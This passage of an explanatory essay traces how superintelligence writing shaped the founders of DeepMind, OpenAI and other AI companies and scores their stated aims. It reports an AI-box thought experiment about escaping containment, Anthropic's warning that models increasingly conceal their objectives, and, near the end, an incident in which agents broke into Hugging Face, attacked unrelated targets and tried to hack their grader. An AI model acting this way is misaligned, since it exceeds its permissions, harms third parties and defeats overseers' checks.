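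In the post, Altman tried to explain why the leaders of AI companies have fallen out so often and so bitterly. AGI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it", he wrote, and "makes people do crazy things". He was referring to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its owner dominate others and corrupts most people who touch it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his clarification that the ring is not AGI itself but "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'". His solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". The two ways he named to do this were empowering individuals and keeping the democratic system in control. OpenAI wanted a voice, he wrote, "but not to have all the power".

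Altman got the image from others. At TED in 2025, the interviewer Chris Anderson showed a picture of the ring and asked about Musk's claim that it had corrupted Altman. *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety* recounts that Anderson said the same could be true of Musk. In his post a year later, Altman applied the accusation to the whole industry.

Parts of the post closely match the emails. Altman had used the phrase "individual empowerment" in an email to Musk in June 2015, so he did not invent that aim after the attack or for the lawsuit, which was about to go to trial. He also wrote that he was proud of having resisted Musk's demand for unilateral control of OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman's email supports him on this, and it is more credible because they also criticised him in it.

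Altman described the pull of Tolkien's ring as something that had affected the whole field, and he admitted to several mistakes of his own, such as avoiding conflict. But his colleagues had asked him in 2017 why he so badly wanted to be chief executive, and the released emails contain no answer from him. In Tolkien's story, good people are also tempted to take the ring to keep it from somebody worse. Altman's first email to Musk, in which he wanted to build AGI before Google could, is a fairly clear example.

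The largest change is in who would make the decisions. In 2015 Altman would have left the hard cases to five people he had picked himself, and in 2026 he wanted to leave them to democratic institutions. This is easier to promise in public than to arrange, but he has since said something similar to his own staff.

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that at a company meeting in October 2026, Altman described three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, gives the details. One proposal was to have an international body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspect the most advanced models once they passed a certain level of ability. Another, the "Demis plan", was to merge the leading laboratories. The third, the "Eliezer plan", apparently named after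 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was for one company to get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman rejected this last proposal, the plainest form of Bostrom's single winner, and preferred the international inspectors.

This account comes from two people who knew what was said at the meeting, so it is less direct evidence than an email. Still, it suggests that Altman opposes a single winner in private as well as in public. He also told his staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for the others to agree. An inspector could eventually remove the need for that reasoning by slowing every company at once. Until one exists, each company can give the same reason for staying ahead that Altman gave Musk in 2015.

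## How did superintelligence ideas reach the founders?

When Altman emailed Musk about AI in May 2015, he already assumed that somebody would probably build AGI and that it mattered who did so first. Writers on superintelligence had been saying this for years, and some of them knew the founders personally. One of DeepMind's three founders had quoted Good in his doctoral thesis, and Altman had recommended Bostrom's book on his blog about three months before the email. It is much harder to tell whether this reading changed what either man did.

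### Four tests of influence

Four kinds of evidence could show that a text influenced a founder, from strongest to weakest:

1. The founder cites the text.
2. A record shows that the founder read the text, or met its author, before acting.
3. The founder's wording matches the text's.
4. The founder's ideas merely resemble those in the text.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when the words are unusual. Few people would write "intelligence explosion" without having met Good's phrase at least second-hand, but anyone might say that a clever machine could solve problems. The founders' two best-known statements do poorly on these tests. DeepMind's slogan shares no distinctive words with Good's famous passage, so it passes only the fourth test. Altman's "light cone" comes from physics, but writers on LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, often use it much as he did,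 which is weak evidence that he had read them or talked to people who had.

Even a citation shows only that a founder knew a text. He may have found it after settling on a plan and used it to explain that plan. For each link, it also helps to ask what he would probably have done if nobody had written the text.

### Shane Legg's thesis

Legg was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He told TIME in 2023 that after reading it he estimated a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and that he had never changed his mind. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university, and in 2003 he started a PhD in Lugano, Switzerland.

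Most of his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is mathematics about AIXI, an ideal agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI learns to act as well as any general agent could in a very wide range of environments, but it needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg used the theory behind AIXI to define a measure of intelligence that applies to any machine.

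In the last chapter, Legg asked whether anyone could build a real superintelligent machine, a subject he called "almost taboo" among researchers. The human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which suggests a capacity of roughly 10^16 operations a second. Legg cited Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for this estimate. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could perform 10^15 operations a second. Even if the estimate was 100 times too low, he thought, a powerful enough computer was only about ten years away. He claimed only that nobody could rule out such a machine, not that somebody would certainly build it.

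He then quoted Good's argument about the intelligence explosion and cited the 1965 essay, so this link passes the strongest test. Like Chalmers two years later, he ended the quotation with a full stop after the "last invention" clause, leaving out Good's proviso about control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quotes the whole sentence.

On the same pages, Legg also acknowledged the danger, writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and might bring great prosperity or "a nightmare scenario". He described the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky was the principal researcher, as perhaps the leading organisation working on the problem. He also named Bostrom among those warning of the dangers, and the investor Peter Thiel among the speakers at the institute's 2007 conference. The institute's Canadian branch awarded Legg a $10,000 prize,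 according to an old version of Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*.

Good's essay probably made little difference to what Legg did. Without it, Legg's thesis would have lacked a famous quotation, but he would still have been in Lugano writing about superintelligent machines. He might have remained a software engineer, though, without Kurzweil's book. Legg spoke to TIME more than twenty years after these events, but his account fits his 2008 citation of Kurzweil and a 2011 interview in which he gave the same 2028 date.

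### What Hassabis took from Legg

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers. Histories of DeepMind often trace the partnership to a lecture Legg gave that year. The Lecture List, a website that advertises public talks, has an undated notice for a lecture he gave while at the university, which may be the same one. The lecture started with "What is intelligence?", went on to AIXI and ended with "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?", almost the same order as his thesis. If the 2009 lecture was similar, Hassabis heard the case for superintelligence from Legg, who had cited Good, the year before they founded DeepMind. That would pass the second test, although the author Hassabis met was Legg, not Good.

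But Hassabis had been interested in building intelligence for much longer. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine* describes him reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and mathematics, at Cambridge in 1994. He concluded that formal logic, then a standard approach to AI, could not be the whole answer. He had been a child chess prodigy and had programmed the game *Theme Park* at 17. Edge's *Demis Hassabis* adds that he later founded a games company, Elixir Studios, and took a PhD in cognitive neuroscience. Chess and games gave him problems to test a thinking machine on, and through neuroscience he could study a working example, the brain. He also had a reason for wanting the machine that did not come from Good. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, he wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did.

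Without Legg, then, Hassabis would very probably still have started an AI company, but he might not have aimed so openly at AGI in 2010, when most researchers thought the idea ridiculous. Even with Legg, he found it hard to state that goal in public. A magazine profile reprinted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes him stalling on stage that August just before the word "AGI". Legg had been using the term since 2002, and he liked to bring up AGI and its risks in job interviews to see how applicants reacted.

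Legg also held a version of the single-winner idea. In an undated LessWrong discussion, he wrote that people should "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that was probably the one that would matter. Hassabis at least partly agreed. *Book review* quotes Mallaby, who writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined a group of elite scientists building superintelligence together at a secluded research centre.

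The word "singleton" is Mallaby's, so it isn't evidence that Hassabis had read Bostrom. Mallaby traces the picture to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a 1985 science-fiction novel in which a gifted boy trains on a space station to save humanity. Hassabis identifies strongly with its hero. The novel appeared twenty years before Bostrom's paper on singletons, and Hassabis could have got the idea of a secret research centre from it without reading any philosophy. On this point, the evidence for Bostrom's influence passes only the fourth test.

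Hassabis now predicts that people will look back and see that they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). But this is poor evidence of what he believed when he founded DeepMind in 2010. He said it sixteen years later, when other leading AI builders were also talking about the singularity, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports.

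### The Singularity Summit and Thiel's money

Hassabis gave his August 2010 talk at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Thiel was one of the institute's main donors, and Hassabis wanted him as an investor. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. He said he had been "preparing for that meeting for a year" and knew that Thiel loved the game. According to Business Insider, Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day.

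Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million, in DeepMind. Business Insider attributes the dollar figure to Thiel alone, but its source, Metz and colleagues, describes a joint investment. Sources disagree more about the size of the fund's eventual stake. Pulse Nigeria estimated that the fund would have received about $164 million if Google paid $600 million for DeepMind, which implies a share of about 27 percent. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* called the fund a small investor. Pulse Nigeria's estimate is more specific, and if it is right, Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis to the head of a fund that came to own more than a quarter of the company.

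Shortform (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Mallaby, credits another Founders Fund partner, Luke Nosek, with championing DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end. But Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel decided to invest during their first meeting. Both accounts could be true if Nosek persuaded his partners and Thiel was easily convinced.

Thiel also liked the investment because it was unpopular. *Book review* reports that by late 2012 he had stopped putting money into DeepMind, partly because it was expensive and partly because he thought AI had become too mainstream. This counts against the idea that he invested mainly because he expected superintelligence, since someone who expected it would hardly have lost interest when other people began to agree.

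Thiel would still have been difficult to replace. Few investors in 2010 were interested in AI, let alone AGI, and Hassabis said Thiel had never invested outside the United States. Hassabis had run a company and might have raised money elsewhere for something narrower, such as software for games. He had also decided to approach Thiel long before the party, so he might have reached him without Yudkowsky. But he would have had much less reason to try if Thiel had not been giving money to people who worried about superintelligence. These writers probably made the most difference to DeepMind by helping it get funding, and they did so more through a conference and a personal introduction than through anything they had written.

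### How Musk came to worry

About two years later, Hassabis met Musk at a conference run by Thiel's fund and visited him at SpaceX, his rocket company. Over lunch, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. Metz and colleagues write that Musk was speechless because he had not thought of that danger, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

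Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This evidence passes the first two tests because he named the book, and did so more than a year before he helped found OpenAI.

Musk had acted on his fear of AI before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He had invested in DeepMind, and early in 2014 he tried to buy it, supposedly to protect it on humanity's behalf. The book may have given him better arguments, but Hassabis's remark about Mars seems to have mattered more. Musk would probably have worried about AI, and Google's AI in particular, even without the book.

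Musk had personal reasons too. According to Metz and colleagues, Larry Page called him a "specieist" during a quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page imagined people merging with intelligent machines, and the best of many kinds of intelligence winning out. Musk later called the insult "the last straw". Their account goes from the quarrel to a dinner with Altman a few weeks later, and then to OpenAI. But the emails show that in June Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan for an AI laboratory, so the quarrel cannot have given the two men the idea, though it may have made Musk more determined.

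Musk had an earlier grievance, the loss of DeepMind to Google. He had invested in the company and made a profit when Google bought it, but he no longer had any say over it. That might have led him to found a competitor even if he had read no philosophy. In August 2015 he hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX, and by the end of the year he had helped to start a rival. Mallaby reports that Hassabis felt double-crossed.

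### What Altman had read

Altman set out his views in two blog posts in February and March 2015, about three months before he acted on them. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's "excellent" book as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

The reasoning in the post also closely matches Bostrom's. Altman thought a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them. It might wipe them out because the resources they need could be useful for almost any goal, or because it could protect itself better with no people around. He compared this to the way we wash our hands without any ill will towards the bacteria. He also thought software able to improve itself might progress slowly for years and then "all of a sudden go vertical", which describes Good's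 intelligence explosion without using the term.

In the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wrote that what happened with the first such machine would be very important, much as Legg had. He wanted governments to regulate development. Among other things, he suggested that:

- companies should show regulators periodically what their systems can do
- beyond a certain point, developers should work only on computers cut off from any network
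- a person should have to approve each step when software improves itself
- the first superhuman machine should do no harm to humanity, watch for others like it, and otherwise have no effect on the world

Altman doubted that the technical safeguards would stop more than accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He cited "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", which Yudkowsky had made famous by playing an imprisoned AI and persuading people to let him out. Altman did not name Yudkowsky, but he thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts of both posts. He also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who was directing charitable money towards AI safety, and "especially" Dario Amodei. The posts therefore show direct contact with Yudkowsky's circle as well as with Bostrom's book.

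Altman could not have picked up these views simply by agreeing with AI researchers in general. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that many prominent AI researchers considered Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex".

Altman's posts do not propose a new laboratory, however, and someone who accepted everything in them could have lobbied for a regulator instead. He went further in his emails to Musk, where he wanted somebody other than Google to get there first. Bostrom's book explained why being first might matter so much, but it didn't say that Altman should be the one to try.

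The form OpenAI took also surprised people who knew the book well. When the founders announced in December 2015 that they would spread AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded with a parable in which world leaders, worried that one country might monopolise atomic weapons, send every household instructions for building a cheap bomb. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys half the planet, and within a week the whole planet is gone. Sharing a technology prevents a monopoly but gives more people the chance to cause an accident. Altman had discussed both dangers in his posts. OpenAI's public plan dealt mainly with the monopoly, although Sutskever soon told Musk privately that they should become less open as they got closer to AGI.

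### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

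Altman's post was partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense. Yudkowsky had warned about AI for two decades and had publicly criticised Altman two months earlier. Smoking Robot describes the post as a retort. Altman also wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI began, so treating it as careful testimony about 2015 would be a mistake.

Even so, much of it is true. Metz and colleagues confirm the part about DeepMind from their own reporting. The claim about OpenAI rests almost entirely on Altman's word, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats it without adding evidence. Altman certainly knew Yudkowsky's ideas by early 2015, but the only book he recommended in his posts was Bostrom's. Bostrom had drawn heavily on Yudkowsky, so Yudkowsky could have been important to the decision mostly through Bostrom.

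Yudkowsky takes no pride in any of this. In 2021 he wrote that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. In his view, people working on AI had begun to cooperate, and Musk destroyed that cooperation by starting a contest over who would own the result. He blames Musk far more than himself, although some of his readers remember him saying that his own efforts had mainly drawn people into AI and made the situation worse. Others think that judgment is too harsh and argue that, without him, the leading laboratories might have grown out of finance or out of technology companies that gave no thought to safety.

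In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a correspondent asks Metz why Yudkowsky had such large effects when Kurzweil, who was much better known, did not. Kurzweil did have one very large effect, on Legg. But Yudkowsky wrote for a forum where people like Legg argued with one another, and he worked at an institute that ran the Singularity Summit, where someone who had decided to study AI after reading Kurzweil's book could meet an investor.

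### What deep learning explains

In autumn 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto published a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for the three, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. One of the students was Ilya Sutskever. The success of deep learning, the method behind the network, explains how he came to the idea of superintelligence better than any book on the subject does.

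Deep learning's success cannot explain DeepMind, which started two years earlier, when neural networks had shown the public very little. Legg believed in AGI without much evidence that it was coming, because of Kurzweil and Legg's own calculations about brains and computers. Hassabis had long-standing interests and did not need deep learning's success to persuade him either.

OpenAI is a much harder case, because Altman came across Bostrom's book and the new results at about the same time. He has said he was interested in AI as a child, and he worked in Stanford's AI lab as a student. His adviser there was excited that brain research made a single algorithm for all intelligence seem possible. Yet when Altman left Stanford in 2005, he started a company that let people share their location by phone, and he did not build any AI for ten years.

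By 2015 Altman was writing that neural networks had exceeded his expectations. One of his examples was evidently DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games. If Yudkowsky's introduction really did get DeepMind started, Yudkowsky very indirectly helped produce some of the evidence that made Altman take AGI seriously.

Even without the superintelligence texts, Altman or someone like him would quite likely have started an AI company in the second half of the 2010s, when Google, Facebook and Baidu were paying heavily for researchers. But it would probably have been an ordinary company. It is hard to see why he would have made it a nonprofit, or anyone would have promised to stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI, if they had expected only better photo captions and translation.

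DeepMind's sale also suggests that its founders took the danger of superintelligence seriously. Facebook offered them more money than Google did but would not agree to their conditions on military use and oversight, and they sold to Google. *Book review* gives other reasons too: Hassabis wanted Google's computing power and thought Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality. Still, two of the conditions they bargained for make sense mainly for people who expected to build something dangerous, and Hassabis had been discussing that danger with Legg since 2009.

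## Do other AI companies speak the same way, and which parts of the idea do they keep?

Most of the other leading AI companies also talk about superintelligence, but this is poor evidence that each came to the idea independently, because many of their leaders have ties to OpenAI or DeepMind. Dario Amodei, whom Altman thanked for reading his 2015 blog posts, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, runs Microsoft AI.

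Other AI companies keep different parts of the idea. A company might believe that superintelligence would make other goals easy, that there will be a single winner, that the prize is cosmic in scale, or that people must be able to control the machine.

### Scoring Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to state a public purpose in its incorporation papers. In 2021 that purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Willison (2026) found that every later version up to 2024 has a simpler ending, "for the long term benefit of humanity", and neither wording includes a promise to solve everything.

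In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He trained as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. This reasoning is close to Hassabis's plan for DeepMind.

But Amodei also puts limits on what intelligence can do. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he pointed out that experiments take time, that data may be missing, that some systems are too chaotic to predict, and that laws and habits slow things down. Even a system he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to wait for clinical trials. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. At that speed, roughly ten times the normal rate, a disease that would otherwise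 have taken 300 years to cure would still take 30. Anthropic therefore scores "partly" on having a final goal that makes other goals easy.

The evidence that other AI companies expect a single winner is more mixed. In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained a document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This resembles Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but Anthropic wrote of "companies", so it expected a small group of leaders rather than one. It was also describing a commercial lead, not the power to dominate the world. Anthropic was raising money at the time, and the prediction gave investors a reason to invest soon.

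So far the prediction looks wrong about companies already in the club. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, after customers disliked several of its models. The prediction may still prove right about newcomers, since few could afford enough computing power to join.

Anthropic's share prospectus, which became public in October 2026, describes AI as a bigger change than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. After Reuters had seen a copy, Gruber (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the offering makes no sense if Anthropic is one company among several equals. In Gruber's view, investors would have to believe it was about to build a "godlike super intelligence" that takes over the world.

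The published numbers don't require that. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to more than $530 billion of computing over the next eight to ten years, or about $59 billion a year. Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, it would need revenue of about $123 billion a year to meet the commitments, less than three times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would require about four times that second-quarter rate. Both targets are ambitious, but Anthropic could reach either one with several strong rivals still in business. Whether its shares are worth buying also depends on their price.

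Amodei does want a group of countries to win, in a sense. In the 2024 essay he supported a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and offer the benefits to countries that joined. If every country eventually joined, the result would be close to the milder form of Bostrom's singleton, a democratic world republic. He is warier of companies. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he placed AI companies just after authoritarian governments in his list of dangers, and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say. Anthropic scores "partly" here too.

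Amodei writes about disease, poverty and democracy, and avoids talk of galaxies or cosmic value. In 2024 he complained that some leaders of AI companies talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

Control is the part of the idea that Anthropic keeps most clearly. Amodei's website describes the company as dedicated to building AI that is "steerable, interpretable and safe". "Steerable" is close to Good's "docile". "Interpretable" means that people can look inside a system and see why it does what it does. This helps with the circularity in Good's proviso, because people then don't have to trust the machine's own account of how to control it.

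Anthropic's prospectus, however, has the same circularity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company's warning to investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". Misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend, could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". This is almost exactly Good's situation, because the company needs the machine's help to control the machine and has to trust it while it helps.

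### The other companies

Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever started, described itself in June 2024 as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its founders planned to advance the machine's abilities as fast as possible while making sure that "our safety always remains ahead". They did not explain what people would do with the machine afterwards. The company is the purest example of treating superintelligence as a final goal, but it left out Good's reason for wanting it. Sutskever has since said he would like such a machine to care about all sentient life. This kind of safety differs from docility, because a machine that cares about people might still refuse to obey them.

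Musk announced in July 2023 that xAI aimed to "understand the true nature of the universe". He thought a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find humanity more interesting than a world without people. This relies on a guess about the AI's motives instead of control over it, and the guess is not very reassuring, since biologists find mice interesting and still sometimes harm them. When Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, it announced that the two would "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". That goal involves value on the scale Bostrom describes, but SpaceX did not claim there that it would own that value.

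In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that want superintelligence "directed centrally" to automate all valuable work. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

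In November 2025, Suleyman called Microsoft's aim "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that are "problem-oriented", mostly specialised, and kept within limits. A superintelligent doctor of this kind might surpass every human physician without being able to design its own successor, so it would not be an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came closer than anyone else to restating Good's proviso, which makes the machine's value depend on control. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI which is not helping humanity "and under human control" is "not worth pursuing".

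DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory founded by the investor Liang Wenfeng in 2023, has used the motto "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity", which expresses only the first half of DeepMind's slogan. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that any advantage a company gains by keeping its models secret is "temporary" and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. Christiano had made a similar argument about technology in general in his reply to Bostrom's book.

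The newest laboratories want to build machines that design better machines, the part of Good's argument that DeepMind's original plan did not need. Axios describes two of them. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Jeff Dean left his job as Google's chief scientist in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up and eventually automate both machine-learning research and scientific discovery. Discovery Loop plans to use its system on its own designs first. If that works, each improvement would make the next one easier to find, and the company could then use the improved system in the rest of science.

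In the table, "yes" means that a company or its leader has stated the idea outright, and "partly" means that they have stated a weaker or narrower version. An empty cell doesn't mean that the company rejects the idea, since companies rarely list ideas they reject.

| Company | A goal that makes others easy | A single winner | Cosmic value | Control of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Yes: "solve everything else" | Partly: "the first powerful AGI" (Legg) | Yes: "colonize the galaxy" | Partly: "Build AI responsibly" |
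| OpenAI | Partly: "unlimited genius" | Formerly: "one dominant AGI effort" | Yes: "the light cone of all future value" | Yes: "preserving human control" |
| Anthropic | Partly: "cure most major diseases" | Partly: "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" | | Yes: "steerable, interpretable and safe" |
| Safe Superintelligence | Partly: "one goal and one product" | | | Yes: "our safety always remains ahead" |
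| xAI | Partly: "understand the true nature of the universe" | | Yes: "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" | Partly: "maximally curious" |
| Meta | Partly: "personal superintelligence" | Rejects AI "directed centrally" | | Partly: "train its models safely" |
| Microsoft AI | Partly: "problem-oriented" | Rejects control by "a handful of entities" | | Yes: "under human control" |
| DeepSeek | Partly: "Unravel the mystery of AGI" | Rejects: secrecy gives only a "temporary" lead | | |
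| Recursive Superintelligence | Partly: "self-improving AI" | | | |
| Discovery Loop | Yes: "eventually automating" research | | | |

OpenAI's "unlimited genius" comes from an early 2025 essay in which Altman hoped that everyone would have access to it by 2035. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* objects that genius does not produce social benefit by itself, because ideas meet resistance from political and economic institutions. DeepMind's plan has the same gap between intelligence and social benefit.

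### What they keep and what they drop

Every company in the table keeps some version of the final goal, though only DeepMind and Discovery Loop state it in its strongest form. This is partly because the goal is useful. A company can tell scientists that their work matters more than anything else they could do, and tell investors that one product could serve every market. The goal also threatens nobody unless the company adds that it expects to own the results.

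Of the parts of this idea, AI companies now talk least about a single winner. The closest examples are an old discussion post by Legg, OpenAI's description of a world it says no longer exists, and a document Anthropic wrote for investors. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek all reject the idea, but they also have a commercial reason to do so, since none of them was the early favourite and a company that is behind gains from persuading people that there will be no final winner. Companies could still hold the idea in private, where they have less reason to worry about frightening regulators and customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI, though a company can believe that without wanting to rule anyone.

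Only DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have spoken of value on a cosmic scale. The DeepMind and OpenAI remarks came from founders talking about the distant future, and the xAI remark came from a rocket company. Only Altman, in 2019, has spoken of a single owner for that value.

Seven of the ten companies keep some form of the control proviso, more than Barrat's complaint about shortened quotations would suggest. It is missing for the two new laboratories that are trying most directly to start what Good called an intelligence explosion, where he would have thought it most necessary. This is only weak evidence of carelessness, because both are very young and a start-up may work on safety for years before publishing anything about it.

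Mission statements, though, usually reduce the proviso to a word such as "responsibly" or "safe" and leave the details to a separate document. Huxiu reports that six of the nine safety risks in Anthropic's prospectus concern AI itself, including self-improvement, and that the company refers investors to its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The scaling policy, which Anthropic first published in 2023, bases the required precautions on what a model can do. For example, if a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger security and safeguards before going ahead.

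A policy like this is more useful than a slogan because outsiders can check whether the company followed it, but it is also easier to change. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, reports that employees described the policy as binding them "to a mast". It also points out that the original version only implied a pause and let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers would not match them. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, lowered its score from 2.2 to 1.9. Good's proviso that the machine be docile had no clause about competitors, and a rival building its own machine would not make the first one docile.

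People also disagree about how strongly Anthropic stated the danger in its prospectus. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to sell shares, since they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic plays the danger down. Nolan is comparing the document with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic's own leaders say. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and almost any legal disclosure would look mild compared with that estimate.

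DeepSeek's cell for control is empty, but one company's motto is not enough to show that Chinese companies in general drop the proviso. Not all of them avoid grand claims, either. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in every way. He expected it to help with medicine, energy and interstellar travel. This is closer to Good's idea than anything DeepSeek has said, and than most of what Meta or Microsoft has said. Liang and Wu differ at least as much as Chinese companies differ from American ones.

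### "In the singularity"

By the middle of 2026, several founders were saying that the change Good predicted had begun. Hassabis placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". In July, Altman went further on the podcast *Relentless*, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that he had been waiting for it all his life. Musk had been saying the same since January. According to Axios, Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", which describes steady compounding with no single moment when everything changes.

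How much they disagree depends on what they mean by "singularity". Vinge, who popularized the word, meant the arrival of minds greater than human, after which the old ways of predicting events would stop working. Axios uses it for the point when machines begin speeding up their own development. Altman had a good case in Axios's sense, because AI was already helping to build its successors. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly for that reason. But Altman's claim was premature in Vinge's sense, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure when he spoke.

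The remaining human work limits the speed of AI research, much as trials limit the speed of drug development. If a research project takes 100 days, and 20 of them are spent on decisions and checks that only people can do, then research becomes only five times faster even if AI does the rest instantly. Going faster would require AI to take over some of the human work too, and Good's intelligence explosion would require it to take over nearly all of it. Hassabis and Altman may therefore be describing the same facts, with Hassabis looking at what people still do and Altman at how fast the rest has become.

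### Amodei's call to slow down

On 9 September 2026, news outlets widely covered Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after three years of work there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that several Anthropic employees supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

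Three days later, Amodei published his essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was self-improvement. The other was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

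He proposed three steps:

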